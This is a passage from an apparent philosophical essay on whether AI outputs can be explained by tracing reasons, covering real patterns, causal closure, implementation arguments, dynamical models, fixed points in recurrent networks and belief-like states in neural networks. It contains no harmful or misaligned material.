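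On this view, two people can find different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and expects many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both patterns are real if Jones and Brown both make money.

He then turns to the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it turns on or stays on. Otherwise it turns off or stays off. Some arrangements of cells keep their identity as they move, such as the glider, a group of five that travels diagonally across the grid. An observer can predict where a glider will be without working out the state of each cell, though stray debris can destroy the glider. Generalisations about gliders therefore need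 a qualifier such as "usually" or "unless something hits it".

In principle, someone could build a chess computer in the Game of Life out of gliders and similar parts. It would need about 10¹³ cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen about three kilometres wide. An observer who knew that it was playing chess could predict a future arrangement of cells by looking for a good move. The prediction might fail if the program played badly or debris broke the machine, but it would take far less calculation than updating every cell.

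Gliders come close to having a law of their own, because a glider's present position and shape determine its next ones as long as nothing interferes. But Dennett's standard also allows patterns found in only one run. The symbols produced by starting at 0.3 have a very short description, "0, then 1001 repeated", even though they follow no law that holds for other starting points. For most starting points, no description is shorter than the symbols themselves. A short description of one run is therefore weak evidence about what the system would have done in another.

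### Levels that predict themselves

A coarse description can also have a law that involves chance. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, developed a version of closure that covers such cases. If X is the detailed process and Z the coarse one, Z is closed in their sense when

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing helps to predict another. The equation means that someone who knows the history of Z can't predict Z's future any better by learning the details of X. They proved that this condition is equivalent to a causal one, in which every detail that affects Z's future is already available in Z.

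One of their examples is a model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If 30 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber, the number there falls by one with probability 30q/40 and rises by one with probability 10q/40. These probabilities don't depend on which 30 molecules are there, so the number in the left chamber follows a probabilistic law of its own.

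The symbols of the doubling map fail this test. If the starting point is random, past symbols predict the next one no better than a coin toss, while x determines it. The counter's low and high groups pass, because the test allows the use of history. Anyone who has just seen the counter go from high to low knows that two more lows are coming. The grouping is therefore closed in this wider sense, but it doesn't simplify the counter, because predicting with it requires keeping track of six situations (first low, second low and so on), as many as the counter has states.

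Rosas and colleagues propose treating any causally closed level as software-like. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b and not on what any particular electron is doing. By this standard, the gas runs software too. The comparison seems a reasonable way to describe the coarse level's independence, but the number of molecules in a chamber doesn't stand for anything, so it isn't a symbol.

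Their treatment of the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, is closer to the case of thinking. The network's neurons are either on or off, and its connections store several patterns. Each neuron's input depends only on how similar the network's present state is to each stored pattern. The similarities therefore form a closed level, and we can naturally describe them as being about the memories. But they are graded, like voltages, rather than discrete, like 0s and 1s, so a level can have its own law and even a plausible subject matter without having discrete symbols.

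Rosas and colleagues note that their method is hard to apply to data from large systems. It also describes relations between variables, and they leave extending it to individual events for future work. So the method can identify a level at which a trace might be worth following, but it doesn't yet explain a particular output.

### Can a rock run a program?

The tests for closure apply to a grouping that covers every state a system could be in. If a grouping only has to fit what actually happened, almost any labels will fit. In 1988, Hilary Putnam used this to argue that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a table of which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

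Suppose the machine alternates between states A and B. Putnam divides the period into seven one-minute intervals. He assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, since radiation and gravity from outside keep affecting it. So no state from one minute recurs in another. He labels the states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the rest B. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. With other labels, it would go through the states of any other machine. John Searle similarly argued that his wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor.

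If they are right, describing a brain as a computer is true but uninformative, because it is equally true of a rock. Many philosophers have tried to block the argument for this reason. Schweizer instead argues that people should reject the version of the computational theory of mind it threatens anyway.

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one trace of the machine. To implement a machine, a system has to reliably follow the machine's whole table, including transitions that don't occur in the run. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock's later states might have had no label. Similarly, the XOR machine's run on 1, 0, 1, 1 also fitted NAND, so that trace alone didn't determine the machine's law.

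Chalmers then finds ways around his own reply. Suppose the rock contains a part that reliably goes through a long series of states, like a clock, and a part that stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial. We can let each dial setting stand for a different starting state of the machine. For each setting, we then label the clock's states with the states the machine would go through from that start. With enough settings, every transition in the machine's table is reliable. This works for any machine that takes no inputs, and Chalmers concludes that such machines have too little structure to describe a mind.

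Machines with inputs are harder to imitate, because the same state has to lead to different results when the input differs. But a device can meet this requirement just by storing every input. Suppose a device does nothing except store the bits it receives as a list. We can label every list with an odd number of 1s "odd" and every other list "even". When a 1 arrives, the label changes, and when a 0 arrives, it stays the same. This holds for every list and every next bit, so the grouping is closed and all the counterfactuals are true. By this test, the device implements the XOR machine, although nothing in it computes parity.

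To exclude such cases, Chalmers divides a computation's state into components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and these regions must affect one another as the table specifies. A system could fake this only if every component recorded the entire previous state. With three components, the records would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, which is too large for any real system.

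This is a good answer for complex computations such as those in a brain, but it doesn't help with the list, because the XOR machine has only one component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a newer proposal that does help. Anderson and Piccinini (2024) require each physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the label it carries. From the list 1, 0, 1, 1 you can work out that the parities so far were odd, odd, even and odd, but from the label "odd" you can tell only the latest one, so the list doesn't meet the requirement. The encyclopedia also describes Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that physical states with the same label should be physically similar, which would exclude Putnam's groups as well.

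Chalmers leaves two problems open. His account still admits the impossibly large fakes, and he thinks ruling them out may take a further condition, such as requiring each component to be causally relevant to what the system does. The account may also be too strict in requiring separate regions, because ordinary computers move data around in memory and a neural network could spread two variables over the same neurons.

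Philosophers also dispute whether unused transitions should matter at all. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends only the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers's reply doesn't refute this. It is fair to wonder how a transition that never happens could affect whether a system is conscious at that moment. Unused transitions matter more clearly for explanation, at least on Woodward's account, because explaining an output includes showing how it would have differed if something else had been different.

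Even a strict account allows one system to implement several computations. The six-state counter is also a two-state counter and a three-state counter, and Chalmers accepts such results. Each description is objectively true, and the choice between them depends on the question being asked.

These conditions also don't determine what a state stands for. In the XOR machine, we could call state 0 "odd" and state 1 "even". An incoming 1 would still change the label and an incoming 0 would still leave it unchanged, so the rule and all its counterfactuals would remain true. The usual labels are right because the machine starts at 0, before it has received any 1s, and because people use its output as the parity of the string.

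## Can equations of motion explain cognition without symbols?

The state wire in the XOR circuit settles near 0 or 5 volts and passes quickly through the values in between, so an engineer can write 0 or 1 instead of the voltage and lose little information. Many devices have no such gap between states. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that one such device, the governor James Watt fitted to steam engines, may be a better model of the mind than a digital computer.

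### Watt's governor

A steam engine speeds up when its fire burns hotter or its load gets lighter, but the machines it drives need a steady speed. Watt connected the engine's flywheel to an upright spindle that carried two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms partly close the valve and slow the engine, while falling arms open it and let the engine speed up.

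If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, the arms move according to this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. The first term on the right gives the outward effect of the rotation. In it, ω is the engine's speed and n is a constant set by the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The second term gives the pull of gravity, g, on arms of length l. The third is friction at the hinges, which opposes any movement with a strength set by r. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging past their resting position.

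The arms rest where the first two terms cancel, at cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). With arms 0.4 metres long and a spindle turning at 7 radians per second (about 67 turns a minute), cos θ is 9.8 / (0.4 × 49) = 0.5, so the arms rest at 60 degrees. If a heavier load slows the spindle to 6 radians per second, the resting angle drops to about 47 degrees and the valve opens further. Another equation, whose details van Gelder left open, describes how the engine's speed responds to the valve, so the speed and the angle continuously affect each other.

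Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imagined one that computes. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, and moves the valve. Then it repeats the cycle. Anyone could write out a run of this device as a list of labelled steps, as with the XOR machine. Van Gelder thought that no such list exists for Watt's governor, because its changes are smooth and simultaneous and any division into steps would be arbitrary.

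He concluded that cognition might not be computation either. A brain, a body and their surroundings might continuously shape one another, as the arms and the engine do, and differential equations might explain this better than rules for manipulating symbols. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) summed up the idea as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

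### Does the arm angle stand for anything?

Van Gelder thought it misleading to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He pointed out that people ordinarily explain the governor without mentioning representation, and that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough for one to represent the other. He added that the two don't even correlate properly, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. His main argument was that angle and speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship he considered too subtle to describe as one "standing for" the other.

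In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel answers each of these points. He argues that a state represents something if another part of the system uses it as a stand-in for that thing. The valve can't respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that the linkage could use. This is the first thing to point out to someone who doesn't understand the governor, whether or not the explanation uses the word "representation". When the arm angle lags behind the speed, it represents the speed slightly inaccurately, but any account of representation has to allow for errors. One thing can also stand in for another even when the two influence each other.

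Bechtel seems right about the governor, though he admits that representations in his sense are nearly everywhere, even in the chemistry of fermentation. The arm angle is not a symbolic state, because it varies continuously and every small change in it moves the valve a little. So a state can have content without being discrete. An engineer can trace reasons without appealing to symbols, by saying that the valve closed because the load had dropped and the arms had risen to an angle that stood for a higher speed.

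### Finger movements and the mapping requirement

The governor also has distinct parts. Bechtel divides it into the flywheel, the arms and the valve, which work on different physical principles. Some dynamical models don't describe parts at all. The best known, which Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985, describes people moving both index fingers rhythmically. At low speeds, people can maintain either of two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers point inward and then both point outward. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in parallel like windscreen wipers. At high speeds, people can maintain only the in-phase pattern.

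Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, presents the model as a single equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is 0 for in-phase movement and 180 degrees for anti-phase movement, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. At both angles the right-hand side is zero, so either pattern would continue if nothing disturbed it. Near 180 degrees, a small deviation ε changes at a rate of about (a − 4b)ε. If a and b are both 1, a − 4b is −3 and the deviation dies away. If a is 1 and b is only 0.2, a − 4b is +0.2 and the deviation grows until the fingers are in phase. The anti-phase pattern loses its stability when b/a falls to 0.25. Near 0, a deviation changes at a rate of about −(a + 4b)ε. Since −(a + 4b) is always negative, the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed. The model therefore predicts that people who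 switch patterns while speeding up won't switch back when they slow down.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model like this only describes behaviour unless its variables correspond to the parts, activities or organisation of a mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between them correspond to causal relations between the parts. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, notes that Kaplan has set the minimum quite low, at one variable that corresponds to an identifiable part and one dependency that corresponds to a causal relation. The finger equation still fails, because the angle φ and the speed that b/a tracks are both features of the movement itself.

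The complaint resembles Cummins's view that psychologists' laws state what needs explaining. Zednik adds that the equation doesn't show which systems it applies to. It works for fingers because they behave like a pair of coupled oscillators, but finding out why they do would require studying the nerves and muscles.

Dynamicists accept that the equation describes no mechanism but deny that it has to. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, argue that a law-like equation explains a phenomenon by showing that it could have been predicted. They add that such an equation supports predictions about untested conditions and brings seemingly different phenomena under closely related models. According to *Movement Coordination* (2009), researchers have extended the finger model to an arm moving with a leg and to a single limb moving with a metronome. Prediction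 alone is weak evidence that an equation explains something, as Cummins's example of the tide tables showed. The extensions are better evidence because they suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on the details of particular nerves and muscles.

Their main example is the daily rhythms of living things. Many organisms keep up such a rhythm for a while in constant darkness and prepare for dawn before it arrives. Bechtel attributes this to an internal clock that represents the time of day. Stepp and colleagues instead propose an equation in which a bodily rhythm y follows the cycle of light and dark, x:

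dy/dt = g(y) + k(x − y_τ)

The function g describes how y would change on its own, k is the strength of its connection to x, and y_τ is the value y had a short time τ ago. The connection pushes y until its past value matches the present value of x. The present value of y then matches the future value of x, so y runs ahead of x even though nothing in the equation calculates a forecast. When the researchers cut off the light cycle in a simulation, the rhythm died out either abruptly or gradually, depending on k. Real organisms show both kinds of decline.

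This shows that a system can anticipate without predicting, but it leaves out a lot about how a particular animal does so. In fruit flies, a gene called *per* produces a protein, PER, whose level rises and falls about eight hours behind that of the RNA that encodes it. PER then inhibits the gene. Mutations in *per* alter the rhythm, and someone who knew only that the rhythm involves a delay could not have predicted which gene to change.

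Kelso and colleagues later connected the finger equation to the activity of nerve cells in the cortex, which Kaplan and Craver take as a sign that dynamicists now see the importance of mechanisms. Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, call this the "Scott Freaking Kelso Argument". They deny that the cortical model is mechanistic, because its components influence one another so strongly that nobody can define the behaviour of one without the others. But the parts of Watt's governor also influence one another strongly, and an engineer can still clamp the arms and see what happens to the valve. The cortical model has separate regions for hearing, sensation and movement, so it seems to meet at least Kaplan's minimal requirement.

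### Explaining without locating parts

The mapping requirement looks less reasonable when we want to explain why different mechanisms behave alike. Nerve cells with different ion channels can fire in the same way. Neuroscientists model this firing with two variables, one for the factors that raise the voltage across the cell's membrane and one for the factors that bring it back down. Ross argues that such a model can explain the shared behaviour because it leaves out the molecular details, which differ from cell to cell.

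In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf defends psychological models that break a capacity into simpler ones without dividing up the brain. One of his examples, taken from Cummins, is the afterimage that a bright light leaves in the eye. When someone looks at a wall, the afterimage seems to lie on it and to shrink as they walk closer. The explanation is that the person can register the size of an image on the retina, judge the distance to the wall, and combine the two. The retinal image stays the same size, so halving the apparent distance halves the apparent size. The analysis attributes all these capacities to the whole person, not to parts of the brain.

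Weiskopf agrees that redescribing a phenomenon doesn't explain it, but answers that psychologists can look for independent evidence of each smaller capacity, just as they can check whether a child who does long division can also multiply. This answer is convincing for the afterimage. If a trick of perspective made the wall look nearer, the afterimage should shrink even though the person hadn't moved. The judged distance is then an intermediate state that affects how large the afterimage looks, wherever that state is in the brain. The finger equation has no such intermediate state.

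A functional unit may be spread across several places. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (2014) points out that strong interactions, not physical closeness, set the boundaries of a bank or a political organisation, and suggests the same is true of the parts of a mind.

### Fixed points in trained networks

Artificial networks present the opposite problem, because their parts are all known. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a list of activations, h, and updates the list after each item x:

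new h = F(old h, x)

Training sets the weights that determine F, the function that updates the network's state h at each step. This update rule is an equation of motion in discrete steps, and each of its variables corresponds to one artificial neuron, so it fully meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement that variables map onto parts of the system. But when h has hundreds of entries, the equation is nearly useless for explaining why the network gave a certain answer. Mapping onto parts therefore can't be sufficient for a good explanation, even if it is sometimes necessary.

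In 1991, Jeffrey Elman made an early attempt to do better by studying a network that predicted the next word in a sentence. After "boys who Mary chases", for example, it predicted a plural verb. Bechtel explains that the network spread its information across 70 middle neurons, so examining them one by one wasn't practical. Elman instead looked for the directions in which the activations as a whole varied most, and found some that distinguished singular sentences from plural ones.

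David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced a more general method in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). They look for fixed points, which are states that the network would stay in if its input didn't change. For a network that updates in steps, they would define

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

which measures how far one update would move the state. They take many states from actual runs and have a computer adjust each one to make q smaller. A state where q reaches zero is a fixed point. Where q gets very small without reaching zero, the network changes only slowly, and such slow points can matter as well.

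Close to a fixed point, the complicated rule F is almost linear, much as a small patch of the Earth is almost flat. A small deviation from the fixed point therefore changes according to a simple rule:

new deviation ≈ J × old deviation

J is a table of how much a small change in each activation would change each of the others. It multiplies deviations in certain directions by fixed factors. A deviation with a factor of 0.5 halves at every step and soon disappears, one with a factor of 1.2 grows, and one with a factor of 1 persists.

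One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had three input channels and had to remember whether the latest pulse on each had been positive or negative. It had eight stable fixed points, one for each of the 2³ possible combinations. A pulse on a channel could push the network from one fixed point to another. Small deviations died away, so what the network did next depended on which fixed point it was near and hardly at all on its exact position. Studying the equations of motion therefore revealed symbolic states in this network, since the fixed points were discrete, stood for the remembered pulses, and affected later steps accordingly.

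### A line instead of symbols

Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) applied the method to recurrent networks they had trained to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The fixed points lay close together along a line, called a line attractor. Deviations from the line faded, while changes in position along it persisted. Each word moved the network's state towards the positive or negative end, and the state's position after the last word determined the verdict. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same arrangement in several types of recurrent network and several collections of reviews.

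Suppose a network starts at 0 and reads "a dull start but a moving end". If "dull" shifts it by −1, "moving" shifts it by +1.5 and the other words have no effect, it goes to −1 and then to +0.5, and the verdict is positive. If the last adjective were "weak", with a shift of −1, the network would end at −2 and the verdict would be negative. The network can add up shifts this way over a long review only if the factor along the line is very close to 1. After 100 words, about 37 per cent of a word's effect remains if the factor is 0.99, and almost none if it is 0.9.

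This account explains a single output, and how other words would have changed it, without symbolic states between the input and the verdict. The position on the line represents the balance of the evidence so far, but the network updates positions just above and just below zero in essentially the same way. Saying that the network had "decided" halfway through that the review was positive would introduce a boundary that matters only at the end.

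Simple addition doesn't work for phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) later found that words like "not" temporarily change the effect of the words that follow. The explanation is therefore more complicated than a single running total, though it still consists of measurable movements.

### Automata that depend on the observer

Other researchers looked for symbols from the start. In the early 1990s, C. Lee Giles and colleagues trained recurrent networks to decide whether strings of 0s and 1s obeyed a simple grammar, then tried to extract a finite automaton from each network. They divided the range of every neuron's activation into equal intervals, which cut the space of possible states into boxes. They recorded which box the network moved to from each box after each input, then merged equivalent boxes. This produced a table of states and transitions that a person could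 read.

John Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that this method can find automata that aren't there. In a network that is sensitive to tiny differences, two states in the same box can later end up in different boxes, as happens to nearby numbers in the doubling map. An observer with coarse measurements may mistake this behaviour for that of a small machine. Kolen and Jordan Pollack also argued that a system's apparent complexity can depend on how the observer divides its states.

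An artificial neuron with a simple rule illustrates the problem:

new h = (old h + bit) / 2

Starting from 0, the string 1, 1, 0, 1 takes h through 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.6875. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into halves, the neuron is a two-state machine that remembers the last bit. A 1 always takes it to the upper half and a 0 to the lower half. If we divide the range into thirds, the neuron is a counter with three levels. A 1 moves it up a level and a 0 moves it down, unless it is already at the top or bottom. Both descriptions hold for every string, so both groupings are closed coarse-grainings, and nothing in the neuron makes one of them its real program.

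Other divisions are misleading. If we put the boundary at 0.4, the neuron seems to store the last bit of every string of up to three bits. But the string 1, 1, 1, 0 takes it to 0.4375, which is above the boundary even though the last bit is 0. An observer who tested only the shorter strings would extract a machine that the neuron doesn't implement.

Kolen's objection is serious, but it applies to some networks more than others. Mike Casey (1996) proved that a recurrent network that carries out a finite-state computation reliably despite noise must keep the machine's states in separate regions of its activation space. The network with eight stable fixed points has boundaries between such regions, and an analyst can find them by checking where a slightly disturbed state settles. The neuron above has none, and the line in the sentiment networks has none along its length.

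Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav (2018) made extraction less dependent on the initial division. Their method compares a proposed automaton with a coarse grouping of the network's states. When the two give different results for a string, it runs the network on that string to find out which is wrong, then corrects the automaton or refines the grouping. This catches many errors, though it can't guarantee that the automaton matches the network on every string.

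### Dynamics in transformers

These methods don't carry over directly to transformers. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, while each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. A state that one layer leaves unchanged may therefore change in the next.

Researchers have nevertheless found some related patterns, several of which Kelly reviews in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*. Geshkovski and colleagues (2025) modelled the tokens in a transformer as particles that attract one another from layer to layer. The particles form clusters, which can persist for a long time before suddenly merging. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the residual stream through a model's layers and reported a structured recovery from disturbances in the middle layers.

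Kelly suggests that a model writing a text may likewise settle into modes of behaviour that are harder to leave than to enter. Kelly proposes testing this by measuring the resistance to leaving a mode and dividing it by the resistance to entering it, but acknowledges that existing evidence doesn't establish the idea. Even if the idea is correct, it would mainly explain why a model persists in one way of responding, not why it gave a particular answer.

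Fixed points have a clearer meaning in models that reuse their layers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly before choosing each token. For many tokens the activations settled at a fixed point, but for some they followed a loop or drifted steadily in one direction. These shapes resemble those in recurrent networks. To explain an answer with them, researchers would also need to know what a position on the loop represents and how the input moves the model along it, as they already know for the line in the sentiment networks.

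## Can a network's output be put down to one particular belief or rule?

To explain a model's answer by changes in its internal states, researchers have to know what those states represent. People rarely consider this question when they explain each other's behaviour. They say that Maria took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, and they assume that she could have lacked this belief while the rest of her mind stayed the same. Since the late 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about whether neural networks contain anything like a belief that can be separated in this way.

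### Exact units and approximate symbols

In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that minds need symbols. Their best-known argument, summarised in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), is that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds its representations from reusable symbols has this ability automatically, but a neural network might learn to handle one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network could at best be the hardware that runs a symbolic program, and that the program would be the proper account of thinking.

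Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed the reverse. He held that the exact description of a network is the equation that governs the activations of its units (artificial neurons). Concepts correspond to patterns over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In one model that turned English verbs into the past tense, the word "go" was a pattern over many sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky hypothesized that any description of intuitive thinking in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared symbolic models to classical mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics. He made an exception for people who consciously follow rules, such as beginners working through a newly learned procedure, because symbols can describe what they do fairly precisely.

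In effect, Smolensky hypothesized that grouping a network's states by concept does not give a closed coarse-graining. Two states that both count as "coffee" could lead to different results because of details the concept leaves out. A trace in terms of concepts would then be like a prediction about a glider in the Game of Life, which is usually right but can fail in a particular run. Smolensky said that he was formulating this position, not arguing for it.

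### Sixteen facts in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a more drastic conclusion, starting from how people ordinarily explain an inference. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. People assume there is a fact about which belief he used, or whether he used both. They also assume that a person can lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the view that beliefs are separate states that have contents and cause other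 beliefs and actions.

They then trained a network, Network A, that seems to lack such states. It has 16 input units, four hidden units (the middle layer) and one output unit. Each input encodes a sentence, with eight digits for an animal and eight for a feature, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

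A network of this size has 68 connection weights, plus a constant for each hidden and output unit. Many of these numbers contribute to every answer, and each helps encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular fact helped produce an answer.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on the same sentences as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added fact, whereas in a database anyone could point to the new entry. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers saw no common feature in their weights and units that would make the networks a scientific kind.

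That comparison raises a type-level problem about what all believers in a fact share, while the Clouseau example raises a token-level problem about what caused a single inference. The first problem can arise without the second, because two networks might store their facts quite differently even if each had a clear cause for every answer.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs, like caloric (the fluid that scientists once thought carried heat), don't exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work this way.

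### One rule behind the sixteen answers

Network A also gave correct answers to two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). Sixteen separate memories would not produce these answers, but one simple rule would. Dogs and cats form one group with fur, paws, fleas and legs, and fish form another with scales, fins and gills. A sentence is true exactly when its animal and its feature are in the same group. This rule fits all 16 training sentences and both new ones.

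So a system could answer every question correctly without storing the facts one by one. For this network, it might be better to ask whether it sorts animals and features into these groups on the way to an answer than to ask which of 16 beliefs was active. If some combination of hidden activations tracked the animal's group, a researcher could change those activations from the "mammal" pattern to the "fish" pattern during a question about cats. If the network used the grouping, the same change should reverse its answers to all the questions about cats. We can't tell whether this would happen just from knowing that many weights contribute to each answer.

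### Activation patterns and dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues accepted that a network might store facts separately in some code that nobody had noticed. Similarly, a word processor can scatter one sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.

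Some critics suggested looking for beliefs in a network's activations instead of its weights. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its hidden units have the activations 21, 75, 73 and 12. These four numbers specify a point in four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point, which might count as the corresponding belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they seldom think about it. But an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, and the network can have only one pattern at a time.

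Other critics identified the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A network can have a lasting disposition that it isn't using, just as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the dispositions in Network A are inseparable, so nobody can say that one was active in a particular answer while another was idle.

This is a good answer about long-term storage, but I don't think it settles the question for activations. A single pattern can hold several facts that change independently. Sussillo and Barak's recurrent network, for instance, stored the latest pulse on each of three channels in one overall state. And an explanation of a single output needs only a state that was present during the run and affected the result, not one that lasts for years. Clouseau's brain activity could show that he used his belief about the train,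 even if the same connections stored both of his beliefs. Network A is too simple to settle the question, because it evaluates one sentence at a time and never reasons from one belief to another.

Others reply that talking about beliefs doesn't commit anyone to a view about inner machinery. Bogdan (2015) describes commonsense psychology as a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people, rather than an early scientific theory of the mind. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that quantum physics also fails to vindicate our everyday view of medium-sized objects, yet nobody concludes that tables don't exist.

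Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, takes a similar approach to automated decisions. Building on Dennett's work, he argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided it tracks the system's behaviour, even if it doesn't match the system's computations.

These replies may successfully defend the existence of beliefs, but they help little in tracing reasons. If "Clouseau believes the hotel is closed" only summarises how he tends to behave, it doesn't show whether that belief or the one about the train produced his inference. A justification may be enough for a bank customer who wants to challenge a refused loan, but finding the cause of the refusal requires looking inside the system.

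### One cause for many answers

A symbolic program can contain a written rule that it looks up, while another system may conform to a rule only because its answers happen to fit. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed a position between these, which Budding (2025) applies to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. W. V. Quine had asked how anyone could tell which of the many rules that fit a speaker's behaviour actually guides it. Davies answers that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single mechanism inside it causes all the transitions from input to output that the rule covers.

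For example, a table that lists the parity of all 16 four-bit strings conforms to the parity rule, but changing one entry changes the answer for only one string. The XOR machine uses the same gate for every bit of every string, so changing the gate can alter its answers for many strings. The machine, unlike the table, has tacit knowledge of how each bit changes the parity.

Budding's example is a network that names the city where a landmark stands. The network might have memorised the answer to each prompt about the Eiffel Tower separately, or it might use one internal structure for every prompt about the tower's location. If it uses one structure, changing that structure should affect the answers to all those prompts, but the network should still place the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin.

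Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, the pattern of shared causes must match the pattern in those meanings, and inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that engages the shared mechanism. He thought networks with distributed representations fail the last condition because a word has no fixed pattern of activation in them. For example, the activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee".

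Budding argues that this condition is too strict. A transformer begins by turning each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity is enough if the network processes similar lists in similar ways. Her view seems reasonable, since the XOR circuit treats 4.8 and 4.9 volts alike. But closeness doesn't guarantee similar treatment, since numbers that start close together soon separate in the doubling map. So whether a language model meets the weaker condition depends on what happens when someone changes its internal states.

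Budding relies mainly on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, and discusses their results for the language model GPT-J. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupted its activations so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back, and found that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model were important. When they changed weights in one of these layers to connect the tower with Rome, the model usually gave the new location in response to paraphrases too, while most unrelated facts stayed the same.

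This looks like the evidence that Ramsey and colleagues asked their critics for, because the edit changes one stored fact and leaves most others in place. But Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that these edits can work in only one direction. After the change, "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower". Budding adds that Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layer the restoration method had picked out. So a successful edit shows where researchers can change the answer, which may not be where the model stored the fact. Budding regards the evidence for tacit knowledge as preliminary.

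Even with better evidence, tacit knowledge would explain outputs only at the level of types. One mechanism might handle every question about the tower's location, and another every question about the Brandenburg Gate. But we still would not know which of two known facts a model used on a particular occasion when either would have been enough.

### Logging thoughts, reasons and mechanisms

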